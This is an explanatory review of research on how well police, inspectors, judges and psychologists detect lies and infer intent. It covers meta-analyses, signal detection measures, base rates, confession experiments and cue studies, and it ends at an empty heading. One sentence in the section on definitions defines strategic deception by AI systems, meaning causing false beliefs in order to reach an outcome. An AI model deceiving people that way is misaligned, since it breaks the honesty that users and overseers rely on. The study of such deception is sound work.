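# How accurately trained professionals infer intent and detect deception from behaviour

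## How accuracy at detecting lies and intent is measured

Police officers, border inspectors, judges and psychologists regularly have to decide whether a person is lying, and often what that person intends to do. They often have little evidence beyond the person's words and behaviour. Psychologists have measured how well people make such judgements since at least 1941, the date of the oldest study in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies of the same question). More recently, researchers have begun to ask how well people judge the honesty and aims of AI systems. To score any of these judgements, researchers need ground truth, which is independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie or of what someone intended.

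On 4 August 2001, Jose Melendez-Perez, an immigration inspector at Orlando International Airport, had to judge the intentions of a Saudi man who had landed from London with incomplete forms and, apparently, no English. The man's documents looked genuine, and a search and database checks turned up nothing. But he had no return ticket, hotel booking or credit card, and was carrying $2,800. Through an interpreter, he said that he was on a six-day holiday and that a friend who would arrive in three or four days knew where he was going next. He said someone was waiting for him upstairs, then that nobody was. In his *Statement to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks*, Melendez-Perez (2004) recalled telling a senior official, "He gave me the creeps." The man refused to answer questions under oath, withdrew his application to enter and flew out the same day.

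The refused traveller was Mohamed al-Kahtani, whom the 9/11 Commission's *The September 11 Travel Operation* lists as a potential hijacker. Mohamed Atta, one of the pilots in the attacks, was at Orlando airport the same day, according to American RadioWorks' *New Details of the al Qaeda Plot*. So the inspector was right, but one correct refusal is very little evidence of how accurate inspectors are. The hijackers got into the country on 33 of 34 attempts, and there is no count of the harmless travellers whom inspectors turned away on similar grounds. Melendez-Perez said Orlando's records showed that about ten Saudis had been refused for various reasons, but he did not say what the others had intended. It is also hard to tell what he detected. Anyone could have checked the missing ticket and noticed the changing story, but his colleagues had to take his word that the man gave him the "creeps".

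Wrongly judging that someone is lying can put an innocent person in prison for years. Marty Tankleff drew suspicion after his parents' murder for showing too little grief. Detectives thought Jeffrey Deskovic was lying about a classmate's murder because he was too distraught, as Pacific Standard's *Human Lie Detectors* recounts. Tankleff spent 17 years in prison and Deskovic 16 before the courts freed them.

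### Lies, aims and plans

Deception means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. The attempt counts whether or not it succeeds, according to the psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition, which is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). Because deception depends on the speaker's own belief, someone who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has made an honest mistake. A true statement can also deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition of lying, Mary has not lied, because she said nothing she thought false, but she has tried to deceive John. The corresponding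 term for AI systems is strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in someone in order to reach an outcome, rather than through error, habit or role-play.

Intent covers both the aim with which someone acts and the plan for an act not yet carried out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives an example of why aims are hard to infer from behaviour. A man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the people inside intentionally, but someone watching him pump could not tell whether he wants to harm them or only wants his pay.

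This leaves three tasks. Someone judging a statement has to decide whether the speaker believes it. An investigator judging the aim behind a past act usually knows roughly what happened and has to work out why. A screener judging a plan has no act to examine, and the plan may not have produced any behaviour yet. For example, a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and people sometimes drop their plans.

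A professional can easily succeed at one task while failing at another. In July 2000 a US consular officer in Berlin interviewed Ramzi Binalshibh, a potential pilot in the September 11 plot, and refused him a visa. The officer had noted a poor academic record and no apparent job or income, and concluded that Binalshibh had failed to show he was not planning to immigrate. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that concerns about terrorism influenced the decision. The refusal therefore counts as a success if the officer is scored on keeping plotters out, but not if the officer is scored on recognising what Binalshibh intended.

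### The standard experiment

Most research on accuracy concerns statements, because researchers can arrange in advance which ones are true. In the usual design, described by Levine et al. (2022), some participants, the senders, produce true statements and lies, often on video. Other participants, the judges, watch or interview them and must mark each statement as a truth or a lie, with no option to abstain. The researchers then score the judges' answers.

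In the experiment that Levine et al. reanalyse, fifty people each answered eight short questions about everyday subjects such as their favourite holiday destination, their least favourite class and their parents' occupations. Each was told to lie on four questions, chosen at random. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers, which produced more than 19,000 usable judgements. Most studies are far smaller. The typical one in Bond and DePaulo has about 41 judges and 16 senders, and each sender contributes one message of under a minute. In 343 of their 384 groups of judges, exactly half the messages were lies. The judges had no polygraph or training from the experimenters, and they did not already know the senders.

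Having enough senders matters more than having enough judges, though researchers have tended to worry about recruiting judges. In the fifty-person experiment, the judges' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. When the researchers instead scored each sender by how often others read them correctly, the standard deviation was 8 points. Each score rests on roughly 390 judgements, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The judges therefore hardly differed in accuracy, while some senders were much easier to read than others, or happened to give answers that were. A study with four senders and a thousand judges gives a very precise accuracy figure, but only for those four senders.

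Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct. Lie accuracy is the share of lies that judges call lies, and truth accuracy is the share of truths that they call truths. When judges assess equal numbers of truths and lies, accuracy is the average of lie accuracy and truth accuracy. A judge with a truth bias tends to answer "truth" whatever the evidence, and one with a lie bias tends to answer "lie".

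### Separating skill from bias

A group of officers that catches more lies than another may be better at spotting lies, or may just call more people liars. Across the studies in Bond and DePaulo, groups that caught more lies recognised fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), which suggests that the groups differed more in suspicion than in skill.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, offers a way to pull the two apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among its uses. The theory assumes that each statement gives the judge some impression of deceptiveness, and that the judge answers "lie" when this impression passes a threshold. Lies make a stronger impression than truths on average, but the two overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

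d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths. A more suspicious judge has a lower threshold for calling a statement a lie, which raises the shares of both lies and truths that the judge calls lies but does not change d′.

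Take two invented judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies (lie accuracy) | 69% | 31% |
| Truths called lies | 31% | 7% |
| Truths called truths (truth accuracy) | 69% | 93% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy when half the statements are lies | 69% | 62% |
| Accuracy when one statement in ten is a lie | 69% | 87% |

The formula gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 for A and −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 for B. B is therefore just as good as A at telling lies from truths, but catches fewer than half as many lies because B needs more convincing before calling a statement a lie. The usual measure of this reluctance, c, is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed, which is 0 for A and +1 for B.

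An accuracy figure means little unless the reader also knows the mix of truths and lies being judged. In the last row of the table, where only 10% of the statements are lies, B overtakes A, and a judge who called every statement true would beat them both, with 90% accuracy. The communication researcher Timothy Levine therefore warns against applying conclusions about accuracy from one mix to another.

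With equal numbers of truths and lies, d′ also limits accuracy. If the average truth is at 0, the average lie at d′ and the judge's threshold at k, the judge gets a share Φ(k) of the truths right and a share Φ(d′ − k) of the lies. Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Accuracy is the average of the two shares. Raising k increases the share of truths judged correctly and reduces the share of lies judged correctly. The gain exceeds the loss until k reaches d′/2, where the two curves cross. Both shares then equal Φ(d′/2), which is the highest accuracy the judge can reach. Judge A, at Φ(0.5) or 69%, is already there. The mean d′ in Bond and DePaulo is 0.24, which gives a maximum of 54.8%. The 54% that judges average in experiments is therefore close to the most their discrimination allows, and removing their bias would barely raise it.

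Bond and DePaulo also report an effect size, d, of about 0.40 for the same ability, and the two numbers are easy to confuse. An effect size (d or g) is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. This d compares judges' average advantage over guessing with how much judges differ from one another. Because they differ so little, a small advantage can produce a respectable d.

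The d′ measure is free of bias only if the impressions that truths and lies make follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can test this with graded ratings but not with lie-or-truth answers. On a short test, a judge may catch every lie, and the z value of 100% is infinite, so researchers commonly score eight lies caught out of eight as seven and a half.

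### When liars are rare

The base rate is the share of people being judged who are lying or who hold the intent in question. Outside the laboratory, it is rarely half, and it can matter more than the judge's skill.

A hypothetical screener correctly classifies 80% of people with hostile intent and 80% of harmless people, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7, seven times the laboratory average. Among 10,000 people, 10 of them hostile, the screener would flag 8 of the hostile people and 20% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or 1,998. Of the 2,006 people flagged, 0.4% would be hostile.

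In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of hostile people flagged and f the share of harmless people flagged, then

share of flags that are right = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

If half the people screened were hostile, the same screener's flags would be right 80% of the time. If only 1 in 1,000 were hostile, a screener who still caught 80% of them could flag no more than about one harmless person in 1,250 for half the flags to be right. At that lower rate, a person flagged by the original screener is four times as likely to be hostile as a person picked at random, which might justify a few more questions but would be a poor reason to detain anyone.

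The example follows one in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which considered 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. With the threshold set to catch 8 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed the test. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 39 and let 8 of the 10 spies through, even though the test then classified over 99.5% of people correctly. (Passing everybody would have scored 99.9%.)

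The same arithmetic explains why a method can be useful for questioning police suspects but nearly useless for screening. For one somewhat weaker test, the National Research Council calculated that a "deceptive" result would be right 81% of the time if half the people tested were guilty, but 0.4% of the time if 1 in 1,000 were. It added that nobody ever knows the actual base rate in a screening programme, though it can be roughly bounded.

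### How researchers know who lied

Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the right answers. In laboratory studies, the researcher decides who lies, so the right answers are about as certain as they can be. But in the mock-crime experiments that the National Research Council reviewed, the consequences of lying, or of seeming to lie, almost never resembled those of a real case.

Studies of real suspects rely on confessions and physical evidence to check whether someone lied. Confessions can be false, as Tankleff's was after hours of interrogation, according to the Innocence Project's *False Confessions Happen More Than We Think* (2011). A confession is an especially doubtful check on an interrogator's judgment when the interrogator's disbelief helped produce it. Physical evidence is better, but it may be missing in the cases where investigators most need to judge what a suspect says.

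An agency can instead send actors through a checkpoint with a forbidden object or into a clinic with invented symptoms. The clinic version imitates malingering, which means feigning or exaggerating illness for an outside reward such as money or a lighter sentence. The actors know they are in a test, so they may not behave like people with a real plan or a real reason to pretend.

Later events settled the question of al-Kahtani's intent, but many other cases remain open. If inspectors stop someone, that person cannot go on to carry out a plan, and even people who never act may have had one.

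When none of this is available, researchers sometimes treat agreement between experts as the truth. But experts who share a false belief can agree and still be wrong. Knowable Magazine's *The truth about lying* reports that many people across cultures believe in cues (observable features of behaviour or speech that might differ between liars and truth tellers) such as fidgeting and an averted gaze, though decades of research have found little to support them. If two detectives distrust a suspect because he looked away, their agreement is therefore not good evidence that he lied.

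## Laboratory experiments in which professionals judge truths and lies

The 54% average for laboratory experiments comes from Bond and DePaulo, who gathered every English-language study of this kind that they could find up to August 2005. The 206 documents they found covered 24,483 judges and 6,651 statements. The judges recognised 61% of the truths but 47% of the lies.

Accuracy varies less between experiments than one might expect. Of the 292 groups of judges that gave lie-or-truth answers, half averaged between 50% and 58%. The lowest average was 31% and the highest 73%, but a group that makes few judgements can score very high or very low by luck. After Bond and DePaulo removed the variation they attributed to the sampling of judges, the standard deviation between studies was 4.5 percentage points. If the remaining differences follow a normal curve, about 95% of such experiments have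 an underlying accuracy between 45% and 63%.

In the same data, where half the statements were lies, judges who answered "lie" were right 56% of the time, and judges who answered "truth" were right 54% of the time. So if someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a witness is lying, learning that an average judge has called the witness a liar should raise that estimate to 56%.

Researchers call the gap between truth accuracy and lie accuracy the veracity effect. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) uses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine this effect and the equal mix of truths and lies in most experiments. It adopts the perspective of Levine's truth-default theory, in which people presume that others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. If judges always recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their accuracy would be 61p + 47(1 − p) per cent, where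 p is the share of statements that are true. They would score almost 60% if nine statements in ten were true, and 48% if nine in ten were lies.

The two rates probably would not hold steady in this way. As Bond and DePaulo point out, people have some idea of how common lying is in a given setting, and liars can choose to lie where others are most trusting. Experiments also force judges to give a verdict. In ordinary conversation, people rarely question whether a statement is true, so truth bias may be stronger outside the laboratory.

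### Professionals compared with other people

Most of the judges in these experiments were college students. Professionals made up 46 of the 384 groups, or 2,842 people. Bond and DePaulo counted as an expert anyone whose background deception researchers considered relevant. These experts included police officers, detectives, judges, interrogators, customs officials, federal agents, polygraph examiners, mental health professionals, job interviewers and auditors, as well as criminals, who presumably have experience of lying.

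The fairest test is to have professionals and laypeople judge the same statements, as 19 of the studies did. Across the 20 comparisons in those studies, laypeople did very slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). Even at the upper end of that interval, the professionals' advantage would be about a quarter of what researchers usually call a small effect.

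A looser comparison includes all the expert and non-expert groups, whatever statements they judged. The experts' average accuracy was slightly higher, at 54.5% against 53.3%. But the studies with experts may have differed in other ways, such as how much the judges could see and hear. When Bond and DePaulo adjusted for such differences, the averages were 53.8% for experts and 53.3% for non-experts, and the effect sizes were almost identical (0.388 and 0.387).

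Across all the studies, experts were also slightly more suspicious, answering "truth" 52% of the time, compared with 56% for other judges. Experience of being lied to may have made them warier. But students often judged fellow students, whom they may have been inclined to trust, while experts rarely judged their peers. When both groups judged the same statements, the difference shrank to less than two percentage points and was not statistically significant.

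Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached much the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students and other citizens, and accuracy was not significantly related to experience, education, age or gender. The two meta-analyses appeared in the same year and probably drew on many of the same experiments, so the second is only partly independent support for the first.

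Professionals have a slight advantage over laypeople when the speakers are children. Gongola, Scurich and Quas pooled 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged children aged 3 to 15, a meta-analysis summarised in Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*. Average accuracy was 54% overall, 64% for truths and 47.5% for lies, nearly the same as for adult speakers. Across the 12 experiments that included professionals, among them teachers, social workers, police officers and judges, the professionals' advantage was significant. They may have learned something from working with children. But in many of the studies the children answered only yes-or-no questions, in interviews lasting a few seconds, and few professionals would choose to assess a child that way.

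### Conditions that raise or lower accuracy

Bond and DePaulo also looked at how the circumstances of a judgement affect its accuracy. For each circumstance, they compared results within experiments that had varied it, and then compared averages across all the studies. The within-experiment comparisons are better evidence, because the studies differ from each other in many other ways. In the table, a positive d means judges were more accurate in the first condition named.

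| Conditions compared | Within experiments (d) | Average accuracy across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video / video with sound | −0.44 | 50.5% / 54.0% |
| Silent video / sound alone | −0.37 | 50.5% / 53.0% |
| Speaker motivated to be believed / not | +0.17 | 53.9% / 53.4% |
| Speaker had time to prepare / did not | −0.14 | 53.7% / 53.2% |
| Judge had prior exposure to the speaker / had none | +0.24 | 54.2% / 53.4% |
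| Judge talked with the speaker / only observed | +0.08 (not significant) | 52.3% / 54.1% |

Removing the sound makes the biggest difference to accuracy. People who watch a silent video do barely better than chance, and worse than people who read a transcript. Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound recordings and full video. Seeing the speaker therefore adds little to what judges can get from the words, which fits the evidence in the next section that visible cues to lying are weak.

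In controlled experiments, judges could tell lies from truths somewhat more easily when speakers were motivated to be believed. But motivated speakers also looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges called 47% of motivated speakers truthful, compared with 54% of unmotivated ones. Bond and DePaulo suggest that anxious speakers resemble the popular stereotype of a liar as someone tormented by guilt. An innocent suspect has good reason to be anxious, and so may look like a liar.

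Prior exposure to the speaker helps a little. In 21 controlled comparisons, judges who had it averaged 55.9% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for judges who did not. Investigators could therefore obtain a statement they know to be true and compare the doubtful one with it. Bogaard, Nieuwkamp and Colwell (2025), in *Breaking the truth bias*, tested this with laypeople and police officers. People who had witnessed a mock crime gave honest or deceptive accounts of it in a structured interview, and some judges also received a comparable truthful statement from the same person. Laypeople who received the extra statement detected deception more accurately and showed less truth bias. It did not help police officers, who remained at chance for both truths and lies.

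The laypeople and the officers took part in separate experiments, and a significant gain in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. The laypeople's gain is also uncertain. An earlier experiment, *A comparable truth baseline improves truth/lie discrimination* (2022), found that true accounts were more detailed than the same person's comparison statement and false accounts less detailed, yet observers given the comparison statement were no more accurate. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that judges may need specific guidance on which features to compare.

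### Police officers and the presumption of guilt

In 2002 Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin showed experienced detectives taped interviews in which people truthfully or falsely denied committing a mock crime. The detectives were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more often mistook honest denials for lies. Meissner and Kassin called this tendency investigator bias.

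A detective who disbelieves a denial could be presuming guilt or expecting lies, since either would lead to the same judgement. Confessions make it possible to distinguish these biases, because a detective who presumes guilt should believe a confession, while one who expects lies should doubt it. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, used confessions to test which bias detectives had.

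Researchers asked male inmates of a Massachusetts correctional facility to describe on video the crime they were imprisoned for, and checked these accounts against the inmates' records. Each man also received a one- or two-sentence outline of the previous inmate's crime and had a couple of minutes to invent a confession to it. Each crime therefore had a true confession from one man and a false one from another. The final tape showed five true and five false confessions, each from a different man, to crimes ranging from car theft to armed robbery. The confessions lasted nearly five minutes on average.

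The judges were 61 students and 57 federal, state and local investigators from Florida and Texas with an average of 11 years in law enforcement. Some watched the confessions and others only listened. After each confession, they decided whether the man was guilty and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

| | Students | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 48.3% |
| True confessions believed | 62.9% | 63.8% |
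| False confessions believed | 46.1% | 67.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The two groups recognised true confessions equally well, but the investigators believed two thirds of the false ones. Calculated from these averages, d′ is about 0.4 for the students and −0.1 for the investigators, who believed false confessions slightly more often than true ones. The investigators were too ready to believe confessions, and detectives in the earlier study had been too ready to disbelieve denials, so both erred towards judging people guilty.

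Most confessions that police officers hear are presumably true, so the investigators may reasonably have expected the same of the video, on which half were false. Kassin and colleagues therefore showed it to 20 more investigators and 21 more students, this time telling them that exactly half the confessions were true. This removed the investigators' bias, and they believed 51.5% of the confessions, compared with 65% in the first group. But they were still no better than chance at telling true confessions from false ones, with an accuracy of 48.5% against 53.8% for the students, a difference that was no longer significant.

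That result matters more for police work than the bias does. If officers cannot tell true confessions from false ones, their belief in a particular confession adds nothing to the general knowledge that most confessions are true, and it does not protect the occasional innocent person who confesses.

The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the 57 investigators made their 570 judgements about only ten confessors, and those who confessed falsely may have been unusually convincing. The researchers remark that the prisoners seemed adept at lying. If the confessions on the tape were unusually hard to judge, that could explain why accuracy was so low, but it would not easily explain why the students did better than the investigators. The advantage of sound over video also deserves less weight, because it was large in this experiment (59.3% against 47.8%) but close to zero across the experiments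 in Bond and DePaulo.

### Confidence is a poor guide

In both confession experiments, the investigators were more confident than the students but no more accurate. Even after learning that half the confessions were false, they rated their confidence at 7.0, compared with 5.7 for the students. In the first experiment, more confident judges tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.23), perhaps partly because the investigators were both more confident and less accurate than the students.

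Larger collections of evidence put the relationship between confidence and accuracy close to zero. Aamodt and Custer found no significant link, and the meta-analysis of children's lies found a small positive one. The team behind the meta-analysis, quoted by Palo Alto University, calls that link "meager at best". It advises adults not to treat their own confidence as a strong sign that they are right.

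The results for experience are similar. Among the investigators in the first confession experiment, those with more years of service were less accurate (a correlation of −0.26) and believed more of the false confessions (0.37). Kassin and colleagues consider whether training and experience introduce a bias. But the experiment had 57 officers judging ten men, and Aamodt and Custer found no significant relationship in either direction across many studies, so it is safer to conclude that years of service do not improve accuracy than that they reduce it.

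One likely reason is that professionals seldom find out when they were wrong, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. An officer who believes a liar may never discover the lie. An officer who disbelieves an honest person may take the lack of proof as a sign that the person hid the truth well.

### The dispute over exceptional lie detectors

A group with a low average can still include a few very accurate people. In 1991 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan reported that US Secret Service agents, the most accurate of the professional groups they tested, scored 64%. They later argued that a few people, whom they nicknamed "wizards", do far better.

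According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, O'Sullivan and Ekman held that people become good at detecting the kinds of lie they have long experience with. In their view, a minority of psychotherapists can quickly tell when people lie about their feelings, and some police officers can tell when suspects lie about crimes. If they are right, averages over mixed groups of professionals judging mixed kinds of lie would miss the skill, because a therapist who is good at detecting lies about feelings might be no better than anyone else at judging a burglar's alibi.

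The main objection is that if enough people are tested, some will score high by luck. Suppose 1,000 people, each with the ordinary 54% chance of being right, judge ten statements. About 89 of them will get at least eight right. If those 89 take a second test of the same length, about eight will do it again and will look remarkable despite having no special ability. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal made this kind of argument about the wizards in 2007 and concluded that chance could explain the results.

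In 2008, Bond and DePaulo analysed 142 studies covering 19,801 judges and 2,945 speakers. They estimated how much people's scores would differ on an infinitely long lie-detection test, where luck would even out. According to Science News, the individual differences were small, and the best individual scores, at about 75%, were no higher than the best that guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

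Such an estimate can be made for the fifty-person experiment described earlier. The judges' scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck alone would have produced about 2.5. Because variances add, the standard deviation of real skill is √(3² − 2.5²), or about 1.7 points. The average score was 55%, so a judge two standard deviations above average in skill, and thus better than about 97% of the others, would have an underlying accuracy of only 58%.

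The choice of speakers can also distort results, because some people are much easier to read than others. A test with few speakers may happen to contain mostly easy ones, in which case judges will score well above 54%, or mostly people whose manner misleads, such as nervous truth tellers and relaxed liars, in which case they will score well below it. Levine et al. repeatedly drew random sets of judges and speakers from the fifty-person data and calculated each simulated experiment's accuracy. Results varied less as the total number of judgements grew, and experiments with too few speakers risked results that others would be unlikely to repeat.

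An easy set of speakers cannot by itself explain why Secret Service agents beat other professionals, because it would help every group that watched them. But the agents attracted attention because they scored highest of several groups, and the highest-scoring group has probably had some luck. Their score of 64% is also less exceptional than it sounds. Kassin and colleagues point out that students who only listened to the tapes in the first confession experiment scored the same.

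O'Sullivan disputed the 2008 analysis. She told Science News that there are significant differences between individuals "if you pick your subjects appropriately", and cited new work in which experienced police officers identified serious lies by real suspects far more often than trivial lies by students. This work answers part of the criticism, because most of the pooled experiments did not test people on the lies they knew best. But real suspects' lies might be easier for everyone to detect, so the work does not show that particular individuals are exceptional. To show that, researchers would have to test whether high scorers on one test also outperformed other people on a new one, with many unfamiliar speakers telling the same kind of lie.

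### What staged lies leave out

Experimenters decide who lies, which removes much of the evidence people normally use to detect lies. Outside the laboratory, some people lie far more than others, and people tend to lie when they have something to gain. A detective can ask who stood to benefit from a death, and an auditor can ask who had access to the account. Such questions are useless in the usual experiment because the researchers tell even the most scrupulous participants to lie and don't tell the judges about any incentives. Bond and DePaulo reject sweeping dismissals of this research as trivial, but they regard the lack of such evidence as a limitation that researchers had not yet addressed.

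Participants in experiments must also judge immediately. People describing how they discovered a lie in their own lives rarely say that the liar's behaviour gave it away at the time. More often, they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Aamodt and Custer add that real judgements often rest on a story that makes no sense, an unanswered question, or a contradiction with an earlier statement. A professional who is good at finding and checking such things would have little chance to show it when judging a clip of under a minute.

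The experiments are good evidence that professionals cannot reliably spot a stranger's lie by watching and listening, at least when the stakes are modest. They are much weaker evidence about how often a whole investigation reaches the right answer. They also mostly concern statements about facts, feelings and past events, and provide little evidence about whether anyone can recognise a plan that someone has not yet carried out.

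Professionals would not necessarily do better outside the laboratory. The prisoners in the confession experiments made up their false confessions within minutes and without help. Kassin and colleagues note that real false confessions often come after hours of interrogation, during which suspects repeat their accounts and pick up vivid details of the crime from other people. Such confessions may be harder to recognise as false than those the researchers taped.

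## Studies of what liars do and what professionals look for

People may be poor at detecting lies because they watch for the wrong signs, such as a shifty gaze, or because liars behave so much like honest people that there are few good signs to watch for. Teaching better signs to officers employed to judge honesty should help if they are watching for the wrong ones, but it will make little difference if good signs hardly exist, however well the officers learn the lessons.

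### How liars differ from truth tellers

In most studies of cues, as in the experiments in the last section, researchers tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth. Coders then use the recordings and transcripts to count behaviours such as hand movements and pauses, and to rate broader qualities such as how nervous the speaker seems or how plausible the story is. For each cue, the researchers compare the liars' average with the truth tellers'.

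The most influential meta-analysis on the subject, published in 2003 by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of how liars and truth tellers differ in behaviour, covering 158 cues. Most of the cues had little or no connection with lying, and the median effect size was about 0.10. Aldert Vrij and colleagues later found that, of the 50 cues examined in at least six studies, only 14 differed significantly between liars and truth tellers. The largest difference was that liars sounded less direct and personal (d = 0.55).

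Liars also gave fewer details, and their stories were slightly less plausible and less logical. Their voices were higher and their pupils wider, which suggests tension, but fidgeting, blushing, stumbling over words and eye contact were not reliable signs. Across 32 samples totalling 1,491 speakers, the correlation between eye contact and lying was 0.00. Later meta-analyses by the psychologists Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt also found that differences in behaviour were small.

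Such small differences can help a judge only a little. According to Levine, the number of details is probably the best-documented cue. DePaulo and colleagues estimated its effect size (d) at 0.30. If the normal-curve formula given earlier for d′ applies to a single cue, a judge using only that cue can achieve an accuracy of at most Φ(d/2). A judge who counted details perfectly, knew the ideal cut-off and ignored everything else would therefore be right 56% of the time. With a cue of median strength, the judge would be right 52% of the time.

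These differences are also averages over many people. Liars tend to speak at a slightly higher pitch, but many honest people have high voices, so a high voice is very weak evidence that someone is lying.

### Brunswik's lens model

People might still do worse than these cues allow because they use them badly. To test this, Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used a method based on the work of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly. In his lens model, the judge sees the truth only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Someone deciding whether a stranger is lying has to rely on the stranger's behaviour, just as a doctor deciding whether a patient has cancer has to rely on the patient's symptoms.

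To test whether judges respond to the cues that go with lying, researchers compare how strongly each cue correlates with lying and how strongly it correlates with being judged a liar. They ignore what the judges say they look for. Hartwig and Bond took the first set of correlations from DePaulo's data and the second from 153 samples of speakers judged by 18,837 people. In the table, a positive number means that more of the cue went with lying, or with being judged a liar.

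| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Seeming ambivalent | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Making eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Averting the gaze | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Judges link most of these cues to lying in the right direction, but much too strongly. Across 57 cues, the correlations with judgements of deception and the correlations with actual lying were correlated at 0.59, so qualities that go with lying tend to make people look like liars. Ignoring direction, the average correlation was 0.25 with judgements and 0.09 with lying. Hartwig and Bond found no cue for which judges clearly had the direction backwards.

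The speakers in those two sets came from different studies, which might have distorted the comparison. Hartwig and Bond therefore looked at 25 samples in which researchers had measured both kinds of correlation for the same speakers. The match was closer on average (0.72), though it ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges were more accurate in the studies where the match was closer.

People presumably respond to several cues at once, so the final analysis combined them. One equation predicts from the cues who is lying, and another predicts whom the judges will distrust. Accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and the truth, is then roughly the product of three other correlations:

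accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict judgements) × (match between the two predictions)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Weak cues limit accuracy most, because the first number on the right of the equation is the smallest. Even a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. In 249 studies of judgements about other things, the cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues to lying were that good, judges with the same habits would reach an accuracy of 0.47.

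The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies, and assumed that the errors of the two equations were unrelated. If the errors had the small correlation usual in other fields, the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86. The match also depends on the accuracy figure of 0.21, and a lower figure would have made it poorer. A single judge who is right 54% of the time about an even mix of truths and lies has a correlation with the truth of only about 0.08. But the cue-by-cue comparisons do not depend on this calculation, and they also suggest that people mostly respond to the right cues.

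One exception is seeming incompetent, which was the quality most strongly linked to being distrusted but had almost no link with lying. The evidence on lying, however, came from only 90 speakers. Many of the strongest influences on judges are also overall impressions, such as ambivalence. Hartwig and Bond knew of no study that had worked out which behaviours create these impressions, so the finding gives an officer no specific behaviour to look for.

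Hartwig and Bond did not analyse professionals separately, but they speculate that people who think about deception every day may rely more on the stereotype of the fidgety liar who looks away. If so, professionals' judgments would match the real cues less well than laypeople's do.

### Combining many cues

Several weak cues together can be more informative than any one of them. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples of speakers for which researchers had built equations to predict who was lying from at least two cues. The correlation between the equations' predictions and whether the speakers were lying averaged 0.52. Hartwig and Bond lowered this to 0.42 because an equation tends to fit the data used to build it better than new data. They estimated that such equations would classify 68% of new statements correctly.

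The 68% figure is consistent with their earlier conclusion that the cues are weak. The 0.36 in the lens equation converts to about 65% in the same way, so the two analyses give nearly the same estimate of how much information the cues contain. The 0.80 typical of other kinds of judgement would convert to about 91%. An accuracy of 68% is much better than people manage but still poor for a decision that could send someone to prison.

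People fall short of 68% partly because they lack the information used to build the equations. A researcher must first collect many truths and lies told in similar circumstances and find out which were which. The equation then gives the most weight to the cues that work best in that situation. An officer interviewing a stranger has no such set of solved cases and has to decide on the spot how much a hesitation or a missing detail should count.

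The 68% is also an estimate from a formula, and combinations of cues can do much worse on new cases. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied people who had appealed on television for the return of missing relatives, half of whom had murdered the relative. A combination of facial movements, the number of words and tentative language such as "maybe" predicted who was truthful with 90% accuracy. But the findings apparently could not identify deceptive appeals in new cases when ten Brinke later tested them, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

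### Doubts about the research on cues

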